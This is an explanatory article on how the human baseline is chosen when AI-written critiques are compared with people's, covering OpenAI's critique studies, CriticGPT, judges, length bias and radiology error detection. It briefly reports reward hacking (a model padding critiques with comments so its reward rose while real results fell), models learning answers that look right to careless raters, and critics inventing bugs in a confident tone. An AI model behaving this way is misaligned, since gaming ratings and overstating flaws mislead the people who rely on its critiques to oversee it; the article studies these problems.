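# Choosing the human baseline when model-written critiques are compared with human ones

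## What does it mean to say that a model writes better critiques than humans?

A critique is written feedback that points out flaws in a piece of work, such as a computer program, a summary or a scientific paper. Code reviewers, editors and journal referees write critiques. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write them too, and researchers have begun to compare the two. One typical result is from OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which reported that models found more bugs in code than the contractors the company paid to review it.

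Critiques can be very short. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes an example based on a story about a king. The last line of the story reveals that he is a character in the video game Minecraft, but a summary of the setting placed the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique pointed out that the summary should mention the video game.

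### Why developers want critiques

Many AI models learn partly from human feedback. People rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. When raters can't tell good answers from bad ones, training rewards whatever looks good to them. Saunders and colleagues warned that a model with careless raters might learn to give answers that look right but contain systematic flaws. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the same worry about research done by AI, where human judges may approve incorrect work if it is hard to check.

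Even experts miss flaws. In one experiment, researchers added nine major errors to each of three medical papers and sent them to reviewers for the journal *BMJ*. More than 400 reviewers examined each paper, and on average they spotted between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about peer review and predatory publishers. In a more recent paper, *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct output.

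A critique lets a rater check for a specific flaw instead of searching for one. A rater who would never have noticed a bug can often confirm it once somebody says where it is, and Saunders and colleagues base their case on checking being easier than searching.

Critiques are also used to train models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that compare two answers, explain the comparison and pick the better one. With only two options, a model can pick correctly by guessing. Even for state-of-the-art models, 20 to 30% of the correct picks came with a flawed critique. The researchers therefore also rewarded their model when its critique matched one that a person had written, and this improved its picks. They note that human critiques are expensive to collect. A developer could stop paying for them if a model's critiques were as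 good, so it matters a good deal how people establish that they are.

### How a comparison runs

In the basic design, researchers ask a model and some people to each write a critique of the same work. Judges then score the critiques without knowing who wrote which. For instance, in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) used photographs that people had posted to an online forum for criticism. They paired a forum member's critique with a model's, removed the names, put the two in random order and asked which one the photographer would find more useful.

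With code and similar work, researchers can also count how many of the known flaws each critic found. They often know the flaws because they put them there themselves, and these are called inserted flaws.

Suppose a program has five known bugs. A person writes three comments on it, each correctly describing a different bug. A model writes ten comments, of which four correctly describe different bugs and six are wrong. Recall is the share of the known flaws that a critic finds. Precision is the share of a critic's comments that point to real flaws.

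| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Comments written | 3 | 10 |
| Correct comments | 3 | 4 |
| Recall | 3 of 5 = 60% | 4 of 5 = 80% |
| Precision | 3 of 3 = 100% | 4 of 10 = 40% |

The model has higher recall but lower precision than the person, so either could fairly be called better. Researchers who want a single figure often use F1, the harmonic mean of the two (twice their product, divided by their sum), and by that measure the person is ahead, 75% to 53%. But F1 gives recall and precision equal weight, and the people who use critiques may not. A programmer who receives the model's ten comments has to check all ten to find four bugs, because nothing marks the false ones. With the person's critique, three checks find three bugs. Finding one more bug therefore takes seven more checks. The extra checking is worthwhile for software that moves money, but probably not for a script that will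 run once.

With a preference rate, the judges do this weighing themselves. The rate is how often they prefer one critic's critique to another's for the same work, with ties counting as half. Suppose ten judges read both critiques of the program, and five prefer the model's, three prefer the person's and two call it a tie. The model's preference rate is (5 + 1) / 10, or 60%. That figure doesn't show whether the judges valued the fourth bug or just liked a longer list.

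Recall has two weaknesses. First, a critic can raise it by commenting on everything. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for the share of human-raised points that it covered, it learned to write an excessive number of comments, and its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. Second, recall counts only the flaws on a list of known ones. In the benchmark from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), that list consists of points that human reviewers had raised about scientific papers and that experts had then approved. A model that finds a real flaw which every human reviewer overlooked gains no recall there, though the comment can still count towards its precision.

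### The full form of the claim

Written out, a claim that a model writes better critiques has six parts:

*Model M beats people P, working under conditions C, on tasks D, by measure m, as scored by judges J.*

The claim "The model catches more bugs than people do" specifies M and m, and roughly indicates D. It leaves the rest unspecified, and a different choice for one of the missing parts can reverse the result.

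The choice of measure alone can change whether the model or the human comes out ahead. In a study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists rated individual comments from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Comments from the human reviewer they considered best on each paper were correct more often than those from the model GPT-5.2, by 92.3% to 86.2%. The scientists also judged whether each comment was significant and well supported. In the same reviews, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's comments were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of the best human reviewer's.

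The choice of judge can also change the result. Ghiasvand and colleagues used four AI models to judge usefulness. GPT-4o preferred the critiques of a small model, InternVL3-8B, to the human ones in 81% of pairs, while Claude Opus 5 preferred them in 9% of the same pairs. The judges agreed much more closely about the strongest model in the study, and all four preferred its critiques in at least 85% of pairs. Replacing human judges with an AI judge can matter just as much. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), which compares literature reviews rather than critiques, experts ranked the human drafts first. An AI judge scored the same contest for overall usefulness on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, and gave 2,490 points to GPT-5.2 and 310 to the humans.

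It is harder to tell how the choice of tasks affects the comparison, but the scientists' remarks in Kim and colleagues' study give a hint. They praised the AI reviewers for opening the code submitted with a paper, which one scientist admitted to not doing regularly because it takes so long. Their most frequent complaint was that the AI reviewers treated normal practice in a field as a defect. Papers with a lot of code, from fields with few unwritten conventions, would presumably favour the models.

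The remaining terms, P and C, make up the human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people under stated conditions. Most of the hidden choices involve these two terms.

The most obvious way the human critics can differ is in skill. They may be crowdworkers, whom researchers recruit through an open online platform for short paid tasks, usually with little training. They may be contractors, hired and trained for continuing annotation or review work, often the same work that supplies a model's training data. Or they may be domain experts, with professional or research experience in the subject. Earlier research on feedback for students shows how much the result of a comparison can depend on the humans' skill. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) summarizes this research as finding that AI feedback did better than feedback from novices and worse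 than feedback from experts. In one of the studies it cites, students who did not know who had written the comments on their academic writing rejected more than 40% of the AI's comments and less than 20% of their instructors'.

The conditions the human reviewers worked under are easier to overlook. The person who found three of the five bugs may have had ten minutes or a whole day. Paying a flat fee per program, rather than an hourly wage, rewards finishing quickly. If the instructions asked for serious bugs only, and the two missing bugs were trivial, the reviewer followed the instructions but is still scored as missing two bugs. The reviewer may have been able to run the program, or only to read it. And if several people reviewed it, the researchers had to choose whether to use their average score, the best individual score, or a combined score that counts each bug found by at least one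 of them.

The clearest example of how much conditions alone can change a result comes from a different task, answering questions about images. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put the same 960 questions to 20 models and to people working under four sets of viewing conditions. Thirteen of the models beat people who saw the image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards. Only six beat people who read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. Both results support the claim "the model outperforms humans" for some models, but for seven of them the claim holds only against people who saw the image briefly.

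Readers can seldom check which kind of human served as the baseline. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this type. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and only one of the others stated a time limit. Some standards call for such details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), for example, covers how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use.

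### Performance and competence

A low human score may mean that people lacked the ability, or that they had it and the test kept them from showing it. Cognitive scientists call this the distinction between competence and performance, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that anyone who compares people with machines should adopt it. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made an error of performance, because the speaker knows the correct form of the verb.

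Firestone's best examples come from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys, either because they don't know that unsupported objects fall or because they have poor control of their hands. So psychologists designed a test that needs no hands. They showed infants objects resting on a surface and objects floating in mid-air. The infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised, which showed that they did know unsupported objects fall. The same approach can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees don't speak, possibly because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Since signing doesn't require a vocal tract, a real gap in competence became the more likely explanation.

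For critiques, this suggests testing whether the score changes when the conditions change. If the reviewer finds the fourth and fifth bugs after another hour, or after running the program, the original 60% was limited by the conditions. But a reviewer who has never used the software library containing those two bugs may not find them even with another hour to read the code.

Human scores on the same benchmark can vary widely. V\*, a benchmark in Kang and colleagues' study, asks about small details in large images. Its published human score is 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues measured 60.6% under the best of their four conditions, on two-option questions where guessing gets 50%. The scores are only roughly comparable, since the new one comes from a sample of 96 questions in a changed format. Kang and colleagues also suggest that some details may have been too small to make out, because participants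 saw each image at a fixed size on a screen. The low score therefore does not show that people cannot recognise small objects.

Firestone warns against the opposite error, which is to imagine humans at their best, skilled and in favourable conditions, and hold machines to that ideal. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this anthropofabulation. His *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that researchers have examined the performance of machines very critically but have applied little of that scepticism to how human performance is selected and scored. Comparing a model's critiques with those of an idealised human reviewer distorts the result, just as comparing them with a rushed contractor's does.

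Models have performance limits too. Firestone describes an image-recognition system that confidently labelled a meaningless pattern a "crossword puzzle". The system had to choose from a fixed list of labels, which helps explain the absurd answer. When experimenters gave people such patterns and a few labels from the list, people chose the system's label more often than chance would predict.

A single line in the instructions may limit how well a critic performs. When Kim and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's limit from five comments per paper to fifteen, its recall rose from 26.6% to 42.3%, and its precision did not fall (93.8% before, 95.5% after). Instructions can also lower a model's results. Ghiasvand and colleagues cut the length they asked of the models from 50–150 words to 30–60, closer to what forum members write, and each judge's preference for the models' critiques dropped by 6 to 19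 points. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to draw out the best performance from people or models, which covers instructions, time, tools, practice and rewards. If researchers spend weeks improving the model's prompt but give human reviewers a single page of instructions, they have done much more to elicit the model's best performance than the reviewers'.

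## Who were the humans in OpenAI's two critique studies, and who judged them?

OpenAI has twice published comparisons between critiques by its own models and critiques by people it paid. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that people wrote the more helpful critiques. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues found that judges preferred the model's. The models had improved a great deal in those two years, but the people, the work they reviewed and the way the researchers chose the test cases had also changed, so the two results don't show how much the models improved relative to a fixed human standard.

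### The labelers of 2022

The people in the first study, whom the paper calls labelers, were contractors OpenAI paid by the hour. All were fluent in English, and most were native speakers. The researchers sent them instructions over Slack and occasionally checked their work, partly by giving the same task to ten of them and comparing their rankings.

The task required careful reading but no specialist knowledge. Each labeler saw a short story, a Wikipedia article or a web page (usually news), along with a question about one aspect of it and a summary, at most a paragraph long, that answered the question. The labeler wrote critiques of the summary, each of which had to make one specific point, so "This answer could be better" was too vague.

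The human baseline came from the same workforce that wrote the model's training critiques. Saunders and colleagues trained the model to imitate more than 15,000 critiques that labelers had written of such summaries, and note that a model trained this way is unlikely to make a point that no labeler would have made.

Labelers also judged the critiques. They marked a critique as helpful if it pointed out a legitimate shortcoming, which was a low bar. For example, when a summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights misspelled "principles" as "principals", the judge accepted three model critiques that gave the correct spelling and rejected two that proposed adding a letter. To check that the model's critiques weren't being counted as helpful just for trivial points, the researchers also had judges mark which critiques were clearly and unambiguously helpful. The model's critiques were helpful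 more often than those of a general-purpose OpenAI model with no training in critique, but substantially less often than the human ones.

That comparison covered only summaries in which people had already found a flaw. This favoured the humans, because it excluded any summary whose flaw people had overlooked, even if the model had noticed it.

Suppose 80 of 100 summaries are flawed. Labelers find a flaw in 54 of the 80 and write a helpful critique of each. The model writes helpful critiques of 40 of those 54, and of 18 of the 26 flawed summaries that the labelers judged to be sound.

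| Summaries counted | Labelers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Only those where labelers found a flaw (54) | 54 of 54 = 100% | 40 of 54 = 74% |
| All flawed summaries (80) | 54 of 80 = 67.5% | 58 of 80 = 72.5% |

The labelers win on the first row and lose on the second. Most of these numbers are invented, but the 54 is realistic. In another experiment in the paper, labelers working alone found something to criticise in 54% of the model's summaries, while labelers who could see the model's critiques did so in 78%. The researchers concede that some of the extra critiques were petty, but the gap still suggests that people working alone missed enough flawed summaries for the filter to have affected the result.

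The filter had a sensible purpose, because the model had to critique every summary, even a perfect one, and no critique of a perfect summary can be helpful. A fairer filter would have kept every summary in which a person or a model found a flaw that a judge then confirmed.

Inserted flaws avoid the problem because nobody has to find them first. In a second experiment, the researchers asked labelers to write misleading summaries that were clearly wrong but would take a reader a long time to see through, and to record the flaws. Other labelers then criticised these summaries with no time limit. The researchers told them to write as many different critiques as they could think of, and to take enough time to cover all possible critiques at least 90% of the time. The writer of each misleading summary checked whether the critiques mentioned the intended flaw.

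Labelers working alone found the flaw 27% of the time (plus or minus about 5 points). When they were shown eight model-written critiques, they found it 45% of the time. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), put this kind of help first. The 45% is the result of people and the model working together, so it can't be used as the model's own score and compared with the 27%.

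The writers had chosen these flaws to escape human readers, either leaving out important details that are easy to overlook or contradicting something the text only implied. This helps explain why labelers with unlimited time and instructions to be exhaustive caught only 27% of them. The passages ran to roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, and the labelers were also told to read only as much of the text as they needed. In an earlier version of the experiment, they spent a little over six minutes on each summary. The 27% is a fair measure of how often these people, working this way, caught flaws that their colleagues had hidden from them. Their recall on ordinary mistakes could be much higher.

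### The contractors of 2024

McAleese and colleagues moved from summaries to computer code and replaced imitation with training on ratings. Contractors rated critiques, a second model (the reward model) learned to predict their ratings, and the critic was then trained to write critiques with high predicted ratings. The result was CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that specialised in finding faults in ChatGPT's answers. Since it learned from ratings, it could learn to make points that no contractor would have written, as long as contractors approved of them.

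The human critics came from the pool of contractors who supplied training data for ChatGPT. Albergotti and Matsakis partly described that workforce in January 2023 in *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete*. They reported that OpenAI had taken on about 1,000 remote contractors in six months, in regions such as Latin America and Eastern Europe, and that about 40% of them were programmers. The contractors in the critique study reported a median of five years' experience with Python, the language used in the test. The paper mentions no independent check of this figure.

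They worked under fairly generous conditions. They spent a median of about fifty minutes on each critique, and the programs were short, averaging around 400 tokens in the training data, or a few dozen lines. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. They could also decline tasks, but declined only 4%, mostly because the task was broken or wasn't in English.

Judges still preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on programs with inserted bugs, and 62.8% of the time on programs with bugs that a person had already detected. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, as did ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt.

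The contractors did better on one measure, as their critiques contained far fewer invented bugs and petty complaints than either model's. CriticGPT made fewer of these comments than ChatGPT, but the researchers describe its rate as still quite high. Contractors who started from a CriticGPT draft fell between CriticGPT and the contractors working alone.

One of the paper's sample critiques shows both the strength and the weakness. The task was to write a program that opens files only if they are inside a folder called /safedir. GPT-4's program checked whether the file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT flagged this as insecure because a folder with a similar name would pass the check. For example, the program would open a file in /safedir_old. But CriticGPT also criticized the program for opening files only for reading, although the task hadn't asked for writing. The researchers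 comment that the critique overstates the other issues.

How much the petty complaints matter depends on who has to deal with them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the automated code reviewer that OpenAI later put into daily use, and remark that CriticGPT was not suitable for deployment in practice. They designed the new reviewer to favour precision over recall. In their account, a comment is worth making if this quantity is large:

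*P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm*

Suppose a correct comment saves a programmer 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. If 90% of comments are correct, the average comment saves 54 − 10 − 2 = 42 minutes. If 40% are correct, it saves 24 − 10 − 12 = 2 minutes. Contractors who rate critiques are paid for the time they spend on false complaints, so the judges in the CriticGPT study may have been more forgiving of such complaints than programmers who lose that time before a deadline.

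McAleese and colleagues also read the contractors' critiques to find out why the contractors had done worse, and they give three reasons in order of importance. The contractors wrote shorter reviews, with fewer comments. They sometimes lacked domain knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular Python library. Some of the inserted bugs were also very hard to spot. The ranking is the researchers' impression, since they ran no experiment to separate the causes. If the ranking is right, much of the gap came from how the contractors worked, and different instructions or more pay might have produced longer reviews from the same people.

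The researchers write that the human critiques do "not represent the best possible human performance", and they think people who could beat the models of the time could surely be found. They chose these contractors as representative of the people who produce ChatGPT's training data. Whether that was the right choice depends on the claim one wants to make.

### How each bug got into the test

Contractors took programs that ChatGPT had written, edited them to add a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had found it in a code review. They then ran a model critic on the altered program. They were told to make sure the critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, and to try a trickier bug if it caught the bug every time. There was no similar test of whether a person would miss the bug.

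On its own, this rule favours the human critics, because it discards the bugs that models find easiest but not those that people find easiest. How much it favours them depends on how reliably the model catches each bug. If the critic catches a bug with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the rule keeps that bug with probability 1 − *p*³.

| Chance that the critic catches the bug on one attempt | Chance that the bug stays in the test |
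|---|---|
| 30% | 97% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 80% | 49% |
| 95% | 14% |

So the rule removes most of the bugs that the critic almost always catches, and hardly touches those it catches half the time.

The advantage to humans was probably smaller in practice. OpenAI did not strictly enforce the rule. The critic that the contractors ran was ChatGPT or an early CriticGPT, so the final CriticGPT could catch bugs that its predecessors had missed. Because the contractors were looking for trickier bugs, the bugs were also harder for everyone to find, including the research team. CriticGPT also had an advantage on this set, because most of its training data consisted of programs with bugs inserted in the same way. McAleese and colleagues found that, before they added a search procedure, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

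The detected bugs came from ordinary work on ChatGPT, where a contractor had given an answer a low rating and clearly described a problem with it. The set therefore contains only bugs that at least one contractor found, which favours the human critics much more directly. As one would expect, judges rated human critiques as comprehensive more often on this set than on the inserted bugs. The detected bugs were also less severe.

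Trębacz and colleagues point out a related weakness in a test they ran on their later code reviewer. The test used only issues that people had already identified, so it couldn't show whether the reviewer was right when it raised something new.

The 62.8% is thus more impressive than it looks next to the figure above 80%, because CriticGPT achieved it on bugs that people had shown they could find. Still, the drop is large. The Elo scale, which McAleese and colleagues use to summarise preferences, makes it easier to see. A critic who is *d* points ahead of another has an expected preference rate of

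*1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))*

By this formula, an 80% rate corresponds to a lead of 241 points and a 62.8% rate to a lead of 91. The detected bugs were easier for people and less like the bugs CriticGPT had trained on. Either difference could explain the smaller lead, and the study provides no way to separate them.

### Twenty-eight drafts against one

Each contractor wrote one critique of a program. CriticGPT's entry was the winner among 28 drafts. The search procedure that produced them works like this:

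1. The procedure forces the model to start by quoting a piece of the program, and the model then comments on it. The model does this four times, which gives four drafts.
2. The reward model scores the drafts, and the best two go forward.
3. The procedure forces the model to quote and comment on another piece of the program, with four different continuations for each surviving draft. That gives eight new drafts.
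4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there have been four rounds in all, for a total of 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 drafts.
5. The winner is the draft with the highest sum of its reward-model score and a bonus for each quoted passage.

The bonus directly rewards length. Researchers can raise it to get longer critiques, which catch more bugs and make more false complaints, or lower it to get shorter ones. At the setting used for the main results, CriticGPT's critiques quoted four passages on average.

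To have the same advantage, a contractor would have had to write 28 reviews and submit the one preferred by an adviser who had studied the judges' past ratings. The reward model had learned what contractors like in a critique, and the judges came from the same pool of contractors. Choosing the draft with the best predicted rating should improve accuracy, since contractors prefer accurate critiques, but it also favours whatever else these judges happen to like.

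The search can't account for the whole result, because on the inserted bugs ordinary ChatGPT beat the contractors without it, both in preference and in bugs caught. On the detected bugs, however, the search may have mattered a great deal. Judges there preferred CriticGPT to the contractors in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT in 62.7%, which puts the contractors and ChatGPT each about 90 Elo points behind CriticGPT, and so roughly level with each other. The two percentages are easy to confuse because the paper's abstract gives 63% for the comparison with people, while OpenAI's summary of the work, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives 63% for the comparison with ChatGPT.

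If that inference holds, an ordinary model only matched the contractors on the kind of bugs contractors find. CriticGPT's lead came from training on contractors' ratings and from picking among 28 drafts. Picking among drafts seems to explain much of the lead, because without it CriticGPT's critiques of the detected bugs could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's.

Entering the best of 28 drafts is fair if a company is deciding which system to use, because it would run the whole procedure every time, and the 28 drafts might well cost less than fifty minutes of a programmer's time. It is a problem for anyone who reads the result as a measure of ability, because the elicitation was so unequal.

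### What the judges could recognise

The contractors who judged the critiques came from the same pool as those who wrote them, but nobody judged their own in the evaluation. This was a worthwhile precaution, because when the researchers let people rate their own critiques while collecting training data, those ratings were typically higher than independent judges' ratings.

Each judge saw four critiques of the same program at once, without knowing who had written them. The judge rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it pointed out the known bug, whether it missed any severe problem, whether it contained a petty or invented complaint, how concise it was, and how good it was compared with the others. Judges also had to explain their ratings, and a more experienced contractor reviewed a sample.

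Before rating anything, the judges read a description of the known bug. They agreed with one another much more often about whether a critique had caught that bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained false complaints. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. Disagreement was highest for ordinary ChatGPT code that came without a bug description. In the 2022 study, labelers agreed on about 75% of comparisons between critiques, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

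A judge who has a description of the bug can see whether a critique mentions a folder called /safedir_old, even if they would never have thought of it themselves. The count of known bugs caught therefore depends little on the judge's expertise, which is a good reason to trust it more than the preference rates.

Critiques are harder to judge when they point out bugs that nobody has described. Suppose an expert reviews one of these programs and notices a second, genuine bug in how it uses an obscure library. The judge has no description of that bug. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors sometimes lacked this kind of knowledge when they wrote critiques, and judges from the same pool would presumably lack it too. Such a judge might well mark the expert's best comment as an invented problem. A judge who trusts the expert's tone might accept the comment, but would then be just as likely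 to accept a false one in the same tone.

Judges certainly accept some false comments, and OpenAI acknowledges that contractors sometimes make mistakes after seeing bugs that the model has invented. The researchers also asked CriticGPT to criticise answers that one contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Contractors who re-rated flawless-rated answers without a critique did so in only 6% of cases. The two groups are not quite comparable, because the first included only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Much of the difference must come from real flaws that people had missed, but some could come from false criticisms that sounded right. In a timed test using coding-contest programs, where the researchers knew which programs worked, critiques did not significantly help contractors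 tell working programs from failing ones.

If researchers repeated the study with senior engineers as critics but kept contractors as judges, the engineers would get full credit for catching the described bugs but might not get credit for anything else they found. The judges might be least able to recognise the engineers' most valuable comments. An expert baseline therefore needs expert judges, like the scientists whom Kim and colleagues recruited, or at least a way for judges to check unfamiliar points, such as running the program on an input that triggers the bug.

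Studies of other kinds of text confirm that experts and non-experts can judge the same text differently. *Style Over Substance* (2023) had crowdworkers and experts compare answers to questions, some of which contained deliberate factual errors. The experts were good, though not perfect, at spotting the errors. When the crowdworkers judged accuracy, short answers with several major errors received an Elo score of 955, and short correct answers received 963. By the formula above, that gap means crowdworkers would pick the correct answer about 51% of the time.

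The pattern also appears with more recent models and in fiction, where quality is partly a matter of taste. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts and lay readers compared passages by human writers with passages by AI models that imitated them. When the models worked from a prompt, the experts preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time and the lay readers 44.0%. Lay readers praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow, while experts gave longer explanations and more often pointed to particular lines. Unlike the quality of fiction, a bug reported in a critique is either there or not. But a judge who can't tell whether it is there has to rely mostly on how clear and well organised the critique is, and language models are good at writing clear, well-organised text.

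### Length and tone

CriticGPT's critiques had more comments than the contractors', and judges may reward length for its own sake. The best evidence for this comes from human reviews of scientific papers. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and lengthened them without adding substance, for example by repeating the summary in other sections and copying in the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 words to 755. The 458 raters had reviewed other papers at the conference or overseen their reviewing. Each was randomly assigned to rate either an original or a padded version.

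The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. The effect was largest for coverage, where padding added 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although the padded reviews covered nothing new. These judges were experts in the field. Padding also swayed the more senior ones, who had overseen reviewing, though somewhat less than ordinary reviewers (0.39 points, against 0.58).

Goldberg and colleagues also compared every rating of a padded review with every rating of its original. The padded version was rated higher 64% of the time. This figure is close to a preference rate, and it slightly exceeds the 62.8% that CriticGPT achieved against people on detected bugs, so useless text alone can produce an advantage of that size.

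Length does not necessarily explain CriticGPT's lead. The reviewers in the padding experiment each saw a single version, whereas OpenAI's judges saw four critiques side by side, which makes padding easier to notice. OpenAI also instructed its judges to favour concise critiques. CriticGPT's critiques were longer because they contained more comments, some of which identified real bugs. But the study did not compare critiques of equal length, so it is unclear how much of the 62.8% would remain if it had.

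It is difficult to make texts equal in length without also changing their quality. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how people judge the quality of written work, used texts that its researchers had generated at different levels of quality. In 99.3% of the pairs, the better text was also the longer one. The researchers then generated new versions in which the weaker text was longer, and had 12 of the original judges compare the pairs again. They still concluded that they could not isolate a bias towards length, because a longer text may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting a text to a target length can change its quality in other ways. Critiques present the same difficulty, because cutting CriticGPT's critique to the length of a contractor's means deleting comments, and the quality of the shortened critique depends on which comments are deleted.

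Using expert judges would not remove the preference for longer answers. In *Style Over Substance*, experts who rated helpfulness favoured longer answers more strongly than crowdworkers did. This preference can do real harm when judges rely on length instead of checking content. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the medical answers that won comparisons were systematically longer than those that lost, and that winning was associated with worse scores on the criteria that matter most for patient safety.

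Tone may have a similar effect. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive a model's answers were, and found that people preferred the assertive ones and assertiveness distorted their judgement of errors. CriticGPT's critiques are rarely tentative. In one sample from the CriticGPT paper, it criticises a short encryption program, invents at least one bug, and ends by insisting that the issues need to be fixed for the encryption to be secure. A contractor who wrote "I'm not sure, but this might be a problem" would have been more honest about a doubtful point, but might have received a lower rating.

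Padding and a confident tone do little to help a critique when the judge is checking it for one described bug, but making more comments does help. McAleese and colleagues found that the models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

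## Does the model still win when crowdworkers or contractors are replaced by experts?

The CriticGPT researchers thought that people who could beat their models surely existed, but they didn't recruit any. Other researchers have recruited experts, mostly in medicine, where a mistake in a document can harm a patient and doctors' ranks are recorded. In 2024, GPT-4 did about as well as junior radiologists and somewhat worse than senior ones. Newer models have matched senior doctors on some similar tasks. But rank and years of experience don't reliably predict who finds the most errors, so an "expert" baseline can be strong or weak.

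### A "superhuman" fact-checker

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, a system that checks the facts in long answers from AI models. A language model splits an answer into separate facts, searches Google for each one, and decides whether the results support it. SAFE does not write critiques, but a verdict of "not supported" serves much the same purpose as pointing out an error. Comparing SAFE with people also raised a problem that studies of critiques share.

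*Long-form factuality in large language models* compared SAFE's verdicts with those of crowdworkers on about 16,000 facts, and the two agreed on 72%. The researchers rechecked a random 100 of the disagreements themselves and sided with SAFE in 76. The first version of the paper called this "superhuman" performance, VentureBeat reported. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who often criticises exaggerated claims, objected that the word might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker", and compared it to calling the chess software of 1985 superhuman. The NeurIPS version claims only that AI agents can outperform crowdsourced annotators, which is what the experiment tested.

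The figures give a rough idea of how good a professional fact-checker would have to be to beat SAFE. SAFE and the crowdworkers disagreed on 28% of the facts. If the crowdworkers were right in the 24 sampled cases where SAFE was wrong, SAFE's accuracy was higher than theirs by

*0.28 × (0.76 − 0.24) = 0.146*

or about 15 percentage points. A professional who beat the crowdworkers by more than that would also beat SAFE. It isn't hard to imagine one who could, but the experiment included no professionals.

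The researchers settled the disagreements by treating their own verdicts as the truth, which is another problem for the word "superhuman" because it assumes that a careful person is more reliable than SAFE. An experiment of this kind can show that a system beats crowdworkers, but not that it beats the people who decide which answers are right. The researchers had also built SAFE, so independent adjudicators would have been preferable.

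Crowdworkers are still the right comparison for some purposes. SAFE cost less than a twentieth as much as crowdworkers, and a company that would otherwise pay them mainly needs to know whether SAFE is at least as accurate.

### Radiologists by rank

Radiologists write a report on every scan, and a slip such as "left" for "right" can mislead the doctor who acts on it. Roman Gertz and colleagues collected 200 such reports and inserted 150 errors into half of them, including missing words, wrong words, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. GPT-4 and six radiologists then looked for the errors. The radiologists were at three levels of experience: two residents, who were still training as specialists, two attending physicians, who had finished that training, and two senior radiologists. GPT-4 matched the radiologists, according to the Radiological Society of North America's announcement,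 *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024).

Whether GPT-4 "matches" the doctors depends on their rank. GPT-4 found 124 of the 150 errors. Residents and attending physicians both averaged 120, and senior radiologists averaged 134. GPT-4 did slightly better than each of the four residents and attending physicians, but clearly worse than the average of the two senior radiologists. The researchers found no statistical evidence of a difference between GPT-4 and the average at any rank, but with two readers per rank they could easily have missed a real one.

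The comparison depends heavily on which senior radiologists take part. One of the two found 142 errors. Since the pair averaged 134, the other must have found about 126, only two more than GPT-4. The two seniors therefore differed by about 16 errors, more than the 14 that separated the senior average from the residents' average. If both seniors had performed like the weaker one, GPT-4 would have been level with every rank.

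*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study with more doctors. It gave 12 radiologists, four from each of three ranks, the same 100 Chinese emergency reports with 64 inserted errors. DeepSeek-R1, a model released in January 2025, did the task twice, once with only instructions and once with six example reports.

| Share of inserted errors found | German study, 2024 | Chinese study, 2026 |
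|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 89% (2 people) | 81% (4 people) |
| Attending radiologists | 80% (2 people) | 68% (4 people) |
| Residents | 80% (2 people) | 45% (4 people) |
| Model | 83% (GPT-4) | 61% without examples, 84% with them (DeepSeek-R1) |

The radiologists' rank mattered far more in the Chinese study. With instructions only, DeepSeek-R1 beat the residents but lost to everyone else. With six example reports, it also beat the attending radiologists and roughly matched the seniors, whose individual scores ranged from 72% to 94%. A researcher could therefore have reported that the model was worse than a qualified radiologist or about as good as a senior one, depending on whether it was given the examples.

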